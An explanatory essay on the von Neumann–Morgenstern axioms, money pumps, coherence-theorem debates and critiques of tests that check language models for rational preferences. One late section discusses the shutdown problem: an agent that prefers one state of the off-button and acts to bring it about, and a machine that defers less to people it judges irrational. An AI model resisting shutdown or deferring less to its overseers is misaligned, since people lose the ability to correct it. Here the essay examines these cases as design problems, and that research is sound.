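# Testing language models against the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and whether the results hold for other standards of rationality

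## What are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and what other standards of rationality exist?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the approach in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that an agent whose preferences meet conditions of this kind chooses as if it assigned each outcome a numerical utility and picked the gamble with the highest average utility. Economists and philosophers have mostly treated this as the standard account of rational choice under risk, though some have always disagreed.

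Since about 2023, researchers have tested language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, against the same conditions. In *Sparks of Rationality*, for example, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on the four axioms before studying how induced emotions change a model's decisions, because much of what they wanted to measure presupposes that the model has coherent preferences. A model that passes such tests is rational in one of several senses, and may not be rational in the others.

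### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a ticket with a 25% chance of $100, a 25% chance of $40 and a 50% chance of nothing is {$100, 0.25; $40, 0.25; $0, 0.5}. A sure $40 is also a lottery, with a single outcome at probability 1. L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. If L ≽ M but not M ≽ L, the agent strictly prefers L (L ≻ M). If both hold, the agent is indifferent (L ~ M).

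The prize in a lottery can be another lottery. For example, a ticket might offer a 50% chance of winning a second ticket, which has a 50% chance of paying $100. The theory treats this as the same as a 25% chance of $100. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, calls this the principle of compound lotteries and warns that real agents may be unable or unwilling to treat the two as the same. Most versions of the theory build the principle into their mathematics without stating it.

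Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries:

L ≽ M or M ≽ L.

The completeness axiom says that an agent offered $40 for sure or a coin toss for $100 must prefer the $40, prefer the toss, or be indifferent between them. It rules out an agent that cannot compare the two. An indifferent agent would take the sure money if it rose to $41, whereas an agent that cannot compare the options might still have no preference.

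Transitivity rules out going round in circles:

if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.

Suppose the agent likes a sure $40 at least as much as the coin toss for $100, and likes the toss at least as much as a 10% chance of $400. Then it must like the $40 at least as much as the 10% chance.

Continuity guarantees a tipping point:

if L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ~ {L, p; N, 1 − p} for some probability p.

An agent offered either a sure $40 or a gamble that pays $100 or nothing would presumably take the gamble if the chance of winning were 99%, and the $40 if it were 1%. The continuity axiom implies that the agent is indifferent between the two at some chance in between. This seems reasonable for money, but the axiom fails if some outcome is infinitely good or infinitely bad. In Pascal's Wager, for example, eternal life with God has infinite value, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every ordinary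 good.

Independence concerns what happens when the same extra possibility joins both sides of a choice. For any lottery N and any p greater than 0:

L ≽ M if and only if {L, p; N, 1 − p} ≽ {M, p; N, 1 − p}.

Suppose the agent prefers a sure $40 to the coin toss for $100. Now suppose it gets the option it picks only if a second coin lands heads, and gets nothing if that coin lands tails. The agent is then choosing between a 50% chance of $40 and a 25% chance of $100, and it must still prefer the chance of $40. It gets nothing on tails whichever option it picks, so the possibility of tails should not change its preference.

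Of the four axioms, independence has caused nearly all the problems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their axiomatic treatment in an appendix to the 1947 edition, and Mongin notes that the appendix had no explicit independence condition. According to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, Jacob Marschak (1950) and Paul Samuelson (1952) separately proposed the condition, and Edmond Malinvaud (1952) then showed that the original axioms already implied it. The four-axiom list used in today's textbooks and in tests of language models is a revised post-war version.

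### The theorem, and how to construct a utility function

Call u a utility function if it assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is then that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is some u for which

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

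Results of this form are called representation theorems. The theorem holds in both directions, which is important for testing. If a set of preferences really breaks one of the axioms, no utility function can reproduce it, so the tester doesn't need to look for one.

The function u is unique up to scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the ranking of lotteries, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same temperature. So it means nothing that an outcome has utility 0, or that one outcome has twice the utility of another. Differences in utility can still be compared. For example, an agent's utility can increase more between $0 and $40 than between $40 and $100.

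The proof shows how to construct u. For example, if $100 is the best outcome and $0 is the worst, we can set u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between $40 for sure and a gamble that pays $100 with probability p and nothing otherwise, and we set u($40) = p. To find p, we can offer the agent $40 or a 50% chance of $100, then $40 or a 70% chance. If the agent takes the $40 the first time and the gamble the second, p is between 50% and 70%, and more offers can narrow the range. If the agent turns out to be indifferent at 60%, then u($40) = 0.6.

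Now consider a lottery over all three amounts, {$100, 0.3; $40, 0.5; $0, 0.2}. The agent is indifferent between $40 and a 60% chance of $100, so by independence one can put that chance in the place of the $40 without making the lottery any better or worse. What remains is a lottery that pays either $100 or nothing, and the chance of $100 is

0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

This is also the lottery's expected utility: 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. The same substitution turns any lottery over these amounts into a single chance of $100, and it follows from independence again that a bigger chance of $100 beats a smaller one. To rank lotteries by expected utility is just to rank them by that chance. (Anyone who prefers to start from 32 and 212, in honour of Fahrenheit, will get u($40) = 140 and exactly the same choices.)

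The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. Philosophers disagree about what the utility function u represents. Some hold that it measures something real, such as strength of desire, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls psychological realism. Formalists, including many economists, treat it as only a convenient way to write down a pattern of preferences. The theorem is the same on either view, but a researcher who says that a language model "has a utility function" may be making a much stronger claim if they are a realist than if they are a formalist.

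### Risk aversion breaks none of the axioms

The expected value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the money itself. For the earlier lottery {$100, 0.3; $40, 0.5; $0, 0.2}, it is $30 + $20 = $50, yet the agent in the example finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure $40. The agent would also choose a sure $40 (utility 0.6) over a coin toss for $100 (expected utility 0.5), though the toss is worth $50 on average.

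This agent is risk-averse, and its preferences are consistent. Its first $40 adds 0.6 to its utility and the next $60 adds only 0.4, so its utility function is concave, meaning each further dollar adds less utility. An agent with u($40) = 0.3 would be risk-seeking, and it would satisfy the axioms too. Only an agent with u($40) = 0.4 maximises expected monetary value over these three amounts.

People often confuse satisfying the axioms with maximizing expected value. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice with the highest expected value as the rational one in gambling tasks, and states its assumption that utility equals money. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-4B, the small model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely, switched sharply from the sure payment to the gamble at about the point where the two had equal expected value,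 which makes it close to risk-neutral. A consistently risk-averse model would have satisfied the axioms just as well.

A concave u cannot explain all aversion to risk. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse a coin toss to lose $100 or win $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse a coin toss to lose $1,000 or win any amount. Many people would refuse the first bet, but few would refuse a coin toss to lose $1,000 or win $1 billion.

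### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais found a more direct conflict with the axioms in 1952. He asked for two choices. His amounts were in francs, and later experimenters turned them into dollars:

- A is $1 million for sure. B is a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C is an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing. D is a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

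Many people pick A over B and D over C. No utility function permits this. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀,

and taking 0.89u₁ from both sides leaves

0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Preferring D to C means

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀,

and taking 0.89u₀ from both sides leaves

0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

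The two results contradict each other whatever the three numbers are, so no degree of risk aversion can rescue the pattern.

It is easier to see why independence is at fault if one imagines a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
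| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On tickets 1–89, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. Without that column, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Mongin restates this using a lottery ℓ, which has a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. B is an 11% chance of ℓ and an 89% chance of $1 million, while D is an 11% chance of ℓ and an 89% chance of nothing. By independence, both choices depend only on whether the agent prefers $1 million or ℓ, so it should take A and C, or B and D. The argument also relies on the principle of compound lotteries, so someone who picks A and D could reject that principle and keep independence.

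Psychologists and economists came to read the Allais choices as evidence that real people break the axioms. On Mongin's reading of the history, Allais was instead concerned with the "rational man", and thought that a very prudent person could choose A and D for good reasons, in which case the axiom is at fault. Others keep the axiom and redescribe the outcomes. They argue that winning nothing after passing up a certain million comes with regret, so the "nothing" in B is worse than the "nothing" in D. This removes the contradiction, but with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, no choice would ever break an axiom.

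The Allais pattern is less common than its fame suggests. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reexamined data from 81 experiments and concluded that the pattern is fragile. It appears when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter presents the lotteries as plain lists of probabilities. They report that in one experiment with the original design and 236 subjects, about 44% chose A and D, 7% chose B and C (which also breaks independence), and half chose consistently. In a laboratory experiment with small payoffs, only 4 of 79 subjects broke independence in either direction when the money was hypothetical, and 6 of 74 when it was real. Asking a language model about hypothetical millions recreates conditions under which people tend to show the pattern.

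### Other standards of rationality

The axioms apply to preferences between lotteries whose probabilities are given. Other standards of rationality address what the axioms leave open, namely where an agent's own probabilities should come from, how much thought a decision deserves, and whether the decisions turn out well.

Probabilistic coherence means that a set of stated probabilities obeys the laws of probability. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 60% must give no rain 40%. For any two events A and B, P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). Ku and colleagues describe how researchers test language models for coherence by asking for each probability separately and measuring how far the answers depart from such equations. Someone who bets against an incoherent forecaster can be guaranteed a profit (a "Dutch book"). Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate,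 such as 99% for snow in the Sahara tomorrow and 1% for no snow.

Bayesian updating is a standard for how an agent should change its probabilities when it gets new evidence. An agent can fail this standard even if its probabilities are coherent at every moment. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and it lands heads. The chance of heads was 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the probability that the coin has two heads rises from 1/2 to 0.5/0.75 = 2/3.

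Subjective expected utility theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage developed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), covers choices by agents who are not told the odds and must rely on their own probabilities. In his example, a cook is deciding whether to add one more egg, which may be rotten, to an omelette. If the large omelette has utility 1, the small one 0.8 and a ruined one 0, the cook should add the egg only if he believes the probability that it is fresh is above 0.8. Savage proved a representation theorem for this setting too, and his axioms determine the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same result when an event does not happen, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it does. Mongin stresses that this principle is not mathematically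 equivalent to independence, although people at the time often confused the two.

Bounded rationality is the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's name for choice by agents with limited information, time and computing power. Simon wanted a standard that fits the capacities organisms have and the environments they live in. His best-known proposal, which he called satisficing, is to search until an option is good enough and then stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term "bounded rationality" now covers a wide range of accounts, some describing behaviour and others prescribing it. It is best thought of as a research programme with no single test.

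Resource rationality turns Simon's idea into an optimisation problem. Of the decision procedures an agent can carry out, the best has the highest expected utility after subtracting what the agent gives up by thinking. If another minute of thought would improve a choice by $1 on average, and the minute is worth $2, the agent should stop, even though its answer will sometimes be wrong. A systematic error can therefore be a sign that the agent is using its limited resources well. Ku and colleagues mention a related use in cognitive science, where researchers use departures from the ideal solution as clues to the procedure that produced the behaviour.

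The term "adaptive rationality" has several meanings. Evolutionary psychologists use it for behaviour that natural selection favoured because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce. Economists often call agents "adaptive" if they learn from past results and adjust what they do or expect. For the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others who work on ecological rationality, a decision method is rational if it works well in the environment where the agent uses it. Even a crude rule like take-the-best, which chooses between two options using the first cue that distinguishes them, can be rational in this sense. Below, "adaptive rationality" and "ecological rationality" both refer to this fit between method and environment.

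These standards fall roughly into two groups. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, probabilistic coherence, Bayesian updating and subjective expected utility are standards of internal consistency, and one can apply them without knowing what the world is like. Judging whether an agent updated correctly requires knowing what evidence it received, but not whether the hypothesis is true. *Inquiry under bounds* uses the philosopher Edward Stein's term, the Standard Picture, for the view that rationality consists entirely of consistency or coherence. Ecological rationality is a standard of success, so applying it requires seeing how a method performs. Resource rationality is mostly a standard of success too, since the gains from a way of thinking depend on the problems it is used on. Much of bounded rationality also belongs in this group.

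Satisfying the axioms and succeeding in practice don't always go together. An agent that always wants less money, with u(x) = −x, satisfies all four axioms but will go broke. A shopkeeper may set prices by a rule of thumb that occasionally produces an intransitive choice, and still do better than a competitor who fits an elaborate model to too little data.

### What a language model does when someone asks it to choose

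Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When a researcher describes two lotteries and asks for "A" or "B", the answer is sampled in this way. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, it will answer A about seven times in ten.

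A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the 70/30 split stays as it is. At T = 0.5 it becomes about 84/16, and at T = 2 about 60/40. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to count the most likely answer or the whole split as the model's preference.

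Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents and may respond to a question about gambles by writing more questions about gambles. Developers then turn it into an assistant that replies by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding answers that people or automatic checks approve of. The assistant can still show effects of the original training. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A preference for "A" over "B" could have a similar cause.

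Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before the final answer. A model can use these steps to multiply each prize by its probability and compare the totals, whereas without them it has to answer "A" or "B" more or less immediately. The steps are also sampled, so two runs on the same question can contain different reasoning and end in different choices.

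## Why should a rational agent obey the axioms?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows which agents' choices fit expected utility maximisation, but not why an agent should choose that way. If a language model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function fits its choices, and one could fairly ask what is wrong with that. The usual answer is that an agent with such preferences will waste money.

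### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any of these for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in return for A and $1, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C and $1, and finally A for B and $1. The agent now has A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start another round.

The first published example of a money pump, from 1955, concerned a job offer. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. An academic has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He would rather still be an associate professor at $5,500, because the post is more prestigious than the assistant professorship and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, he prefers the full professorship to the associate one. A dean who charges him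 $20 for each change of contract makes $60 by the time he is back at the full professorship. The academic goes by prestige when the salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart, which is not a silly rule.

The argument first assumes that the agent will pay at every step. Gustafsson defends this by arguing that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so they would pay some price, perhaps a cent, to get it. If the agent doesn't care about money, the trader can ask for something else it values.

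The money-pump argument also assumes that the agent doesn't look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last. It would accept the third swap if it got that far, so accepting the second would leave it with A and $3 less. Refusing the second would leave it with C and $1 less, which it prefers. It therefore accepts the first swap and refuses the second, paying $1 in total for an item it prefers to A.

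Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump, and describes another that works on agents who have it. The agent starts with A and knows that the trader will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Keep A and pay $1.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

At the third offer the agent would take C, so refusing the second offer means ending up with C. The agent prefers B to C, so it would take B at the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with B. The agent prefers A to B by more than $1, so it pays the $1, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

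Finally, a money pump requires a trader who knows the agent's preferences and wants to exploit them. Gustafsson argues that such a trader need only be possible, because preferences that would force a loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. One can reply that a weakness does no harm if nobody exploits it, and whether inconsistency leads to losses in practice is an empirical question that can't be settled by a money-pump argument.

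An agent could also plan to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that an agent can depart from expected utility in this way and still avoid dominated strategies. (A strategy is dominated if another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.) The paper questions whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible, while Gustafsson questions whether it is rational. When the third offer comes, the resolute agent has A and would rather have C, so refusing means choosing what it likes less. If it no longer prefers C to A, then its preferences are no longer cyclic, as the money-pump argument recommends. If it refuses only because it planned to, it is following a plan that no longer serves a purpose. This seems to me a good reply when the agent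 has to act against a strict preference, but a much weaker one when the agent has no preference to act against.

Even a successful pump of this kind does not establish that a rational agent must have transitive preferences. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) points out that it covers only cycles of strict preference. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C, also violates transitivity. Gustafsson extends the pump to this agent by making A slightly worse. The agent should prefer C to A minus a cent. If it still prefers A minus a cent to B, its preferences form a strict cycle and the pump works again.

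### Preferences with gaps

Completeness needs a separate argument, because an agent can violate it without having cyclic preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. They still have no preference when $1 is added to the egg, so Thornley calls this a "preferential gap" rather than indifference.

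*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) quotes a traditional defence of completeness: "people, in the end, make choices". But picking the egg when forced to choose does not show that the person ranks it at least as high as the album. The same paper lists ordinary reasons a comparison might fail, such as too little time or too much computation, and names Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann among those who denied that rationality requires completeness.

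A money pump can also exploit gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose the agent starts with the egg plus $1, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. In each swap, it gets something it doesn't consider worse than what it gives up, yet it ends up a dollar poorer. But its preferences didn't require either swap, so an agent with the same preferences could have kept the album.

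Gustafsson has a version that is meant to force the loss. He first argues that the mistake in the egg example is the first swap. By the time of the second, A+ is gone, and the agent has no preference between what remains. So an agent with gaps should be cautious, and never give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with something worse and cannot leave it with anything better. Now suppose it starts with the plain egg and faces these offers, again ending with the first one it accepts:

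1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. A cautious agent therefore takes the album at the third offer, since continuing might leave it with the album and $1 less. At the second offer, it is choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and might take either. So at the first offer, it pays $1 rather than risk paying $2, and ends up paying for an egg it could have kept for free.

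Thornley replies that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A+ for the album, it won't accept the plain egg. In the four-offer case, if it turns down the album, it won't later pay $1 for it, so it has no reason to be cautious.

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance what it will be offered. Suppose the agent turned down X, and the rule now forbids Y because Y is worse than X, leaving only Z. If Z were worse than Y, then by transitivity it would also be worse than X. Both later options would then be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X.

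One commenter on Thornley's post found a case where the rule goes wrong. You turn down X for a clearly better gamble, and you are unlucky. Someone then offers you something slightly worse than X but better than what you won. The rule requires you to refuse, which would be silly. Thornley agreed, and restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned X down. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a set of theorems from 2023, defends the general claim that agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies, against John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that they cannot.

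Gustafsson would object that the rule makes a rejected option matter after it is gone, since he holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. I think the objection is weak here. When two remaining options are unranked, the agent has to choose between them somehow, and it loses nothing by basing that choice on the past.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

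Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent who does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. They infer that advanced AI systems will be expected-utility maximisers, since such systems presumably won't follow dominated strategies. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or Savage's theorem. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but its proof assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley's counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences that never chooses an option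 it strictly disprefers to one it previously turned down. This agent avoids dominated strategies even though no single utility function represents it.

Several commenters objected to the post's title. One compared it to claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley answered that people may use the term "coherence theorem" as they like, but on any definition, either the theorem doesn't exist or it doesn't support the conclusion about AI.

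A more substantial objection was that an agent following the rule will look as if it had complete preferences. For example, once it has chosen the album over the egg plus $1, it behaves as though it had ranked them. One reply in the thread concedes that such an agent must act as if its preferences were complete after enough varied choices, but adds that this might take a very long time or never happen. Thornley also denied that behaviour alone can settle the question, because whether an agent has lost anything depends on what its preferences are about. An agent that keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades.

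Another commenter asked for an example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and objected that a rock also escapes the complete class theorem because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that one can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and instead described an agent with gaps in its preferences. The commenter asked what that agent would do in particular situations, and the two did not resolve this.

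I think Thornley is right about the theorems. He also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on completeness, and concludes that money pumps have established none of these axioms. This is true of the full axioms, but Gustafsson's narrower arguments against strict cycles and against the Allais choices don't rely on completeness. So a strict cycle in a model's preferences would be much better evidence of a fault than incompleteness would be.

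### Reasonable violations of independence

Like Allais, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends choosing A (a sure $1 million) over B (which has a 1% chance of nothing) and D (a 10% chance of $5 million) over C (an 11% chance of $1 million). The theory behind this defence is called risk-weighted expected utility. One starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are not certain. With utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the four lotteries are worth:

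- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The agent prefers A to B and D to C, as Allais's prudent person does. It does so because it cares about how good and bad outcomes are spread across a lottery as well as about their average, not because it is mistaken about the odds.

Gustafsson replies with another money pump. This agent would swap a sure $1 million for ℓ, the 10/11 chance of $5 million, because it values ℓ at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. Suppose it has $1 million, and a trader is about to draw one of a hundred tickets, numbered 1 to 100. If the ticket is between 90 and 100, the trader will offer ℓ for the million. The agent knows that it would accept, so waiting gives it an 89% chance of $1 million and an 11% chance of ℓ, which is B. It prefers A to B, even with $1 taken off A, so it pays the trader $1 not to make an offer that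 it could have refused for free. An agent that makes the Allais choices but prefers the sure million to ℓ will likewise pay to stop D from turning into C.

Buchak argues that the agent cannot choose at the start to refuse the later offer, because it cannot make its future self refuse. Gustafsson replies that the agent's own preferences are what rule this out. This is a fair point, but it will persuade only those who already think that an agent should evaluate each later choice without regard to the risks it has already escaped. Someone who shares Allais's concern for the lottery as a whole has a reason to reject that assumption.

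A different objection, from a commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, is that a trader can exploit a violation of independence only if the stated probabilities are right, and an agent that believes other odds may think the trades are a good deal. Another commenter replies that the trader needs only a source of chance whose odds everyone accepts, such as a well-tested coin. Moreover, in the ticket example, the odds affect only whether the agent pays. If it pays, it is $1 worse off than if it had kept its million, whichever ticket comes up.

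Someone who rejects completeness may also have to reject independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, independence conflicts with negative dominance. This is the principle that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proposes giving up independence.

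### Reasonable violations of continuity

Suppose you prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death to get the second bar. This violates the continuity axiom, which requires you to accept the gamble if the chance of death is small enough.

One reply is that people do accept small chances of death, for instance by crossing a road to reach a shop. This shows that few people refuse every such chance, but it doesn't show that refusing is irrational. Gustafsson looks for a money pump against an agent that does refuse and finds only what he calls "almost" a money pump. The agent would pay a fixed sum, say $1, to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and the same $1 to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. The second payment looks extravagant, but it buys the agent a lower risk of death, so the agent isn't guaranteed to lose out. Gustafsson also concedes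 that if an agent may rationally regard one outcome as infinitely worse than another, its preferences may justify such payments. Money-pump arguments support continuity less than they support the other three axioms.

### When breaking an axiom is the aim

Some researchers want AI systems to break the axioms. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that developers who train language models on human preferences ask people which of two answers is better, usually without letting them say that the two are incomparable. Someone who sees the same incomparable pair twice may choose differently each time, and so look irrational to the system learning from those choices. In the paper's model, a machine has less reason to defer to a person if it treats that person as irrational and is too certain of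 what they want. The paper proposes letting the machine represent incomplete preferences.

Preferential gaps might also help with the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that does its job well, shuts down when someone presses a button, and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press. Benavoli and colleagues cite a proof by Thornley that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other and try to bring it about. Thornley's proposal relies on preferential gaps. If an agent has a gap between shutting down early and shutting down late, a slightly better result from staying on won't give it a reason to interfere with the button. If the agent were merely indifferent, any small advantage would make it prefer one option.

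Benavoli and colleagues' solution is to give up continuity as well. They give the shutdown instruction "lexical priority", which means the agent first compares its options by whether they respect the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. With ordinary utilities, if a designer set the value of obeying at 1,000, a task worth 1,001 would outweigh it, whereas no task can outweigh an instruction that has lexical priority. Utilities of this kind are called non-Archimedean, because no number of smaller gains adds up to the larger one.

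But the candy-bar problem also applies here. If obeying has absolute priority, an agent would have to abandon its task if that reduced its chance of accidentally disobeying from one in a billion to one in two billion. A designer who wants the agent to get any work done would probably have to let it ignore very small risks, which departs from strict lexical priority.

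## How can the axioms be tested on a language model?

The axioms apply to every possible lottery, but a researcher can only ask about some of them. One clear cycle is enough to refute transitivity, but no number of consistent answers can prove it, because there could be a cycle among lotteries the researcher didn't ask about. Continuity is harder to test because it requires only that a tipping point exist at some probability, and no finite list of answers can rule that out. For example, an agent that would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar would answer most questionnaires the same way as an agent that would accept a one-in-a-trillion risk. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that conditions of this kind place no restrictions on finite data, and recommends using tests that economists designed for such data.

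### One test for each axiom

Tak and colleagues wrote a separate test for each of the four axioms. In each question, the model sees two options, A and B, and must answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". Its score is the share of cases in which its answers comply with the axiom being tested.

Researchers test completeness by asking the model each question twice, with the order of the options swapped the second time. One question offers $100 today or $105 tomorrow. The model satisfies the axiom if it picks the same option both times. The researchers count a violation if it calls the options incomparable or if its choice changes with the order.

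A model that always answers "A" will take the $100 in one version and the $105 in the other, so it scores as incomplete. That is a fault, but it may come from a bias towards the first option rather than an inability to compare the two. The test can also miss real gaps. The prompt includes the instruction "You must choose one option", and none of the permitted answers means that the options are incomparable. A model with a gap could settle every such case by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the larger number, and score 100%. The test lacks the step needed to find a gap, which is to improve one option slightly, like the $1 added to the Fabergé egg, and see whether the model still has no preference.

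To test transitivity, Tak and colleagues take three options, ask about all three pairs and look for a cycle. In one example, the options are to tell a lie that saves a life, to tell the truth and let the person die, and to stay silent and let the person die. The model has to say which option in each pair is morally better. A model that always answers "A" passes, because it ranks the lie above the truth, silence above the truth, and the lie above silence, which is consistent. If the second and third questions had listed their options in the opposite order, always answering "A" would have produced a cycle.

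Random answers also do fairly well. Three pairs with two possible answers each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, and only two of these are cycles, so a model that answers at random satisfies transitivity in 75% of triples. If the model may also answer "Indifferent", there are 27 patterns. Two are strict cycles, but 14 violate transitivity in some way, for instance by ranking A equal to B and B equal to C but A above C. Random answers would then score 93% if the researcher counts only strict cycles, and 48% if every violation counts. A score of 90% is therefore slightly worse than chance by the first count and much better than chance by the second.

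Longer lists make the test harder to pass by luck. If a model compares every pair from a list of five options, 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers (12%) fit a single ranking. With seven options, about one pattern in 416 does.

In the continuity test, a model chooses between $20 for sure and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. Tak and colleagues vary p from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and a model complies if it switches between the gamble and the sure money only once. This mostly tests whether a model consistently prefers a better chance of the bigger prize. An agent that won't accept any risk of ending up with $10 refuses the gamble at 95% and takes it at 100%, when the gamble has become a sure $30. It violates the continuity axiom but passes the test because it switches exactly once. An agent that switches back and forth scores lower, even though it may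 have several tipping points and the axiom requires at least one.

The prompt for this test also includes the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain." On average the gamble pays $10 + $20p, which equals $20 when p is 50%. To follow this instruction, a model only has to work out whether p is above or below 50%. Passing shows that the model can do the arithmetic, but it reveals very little about what the model would choose without a stated goal.

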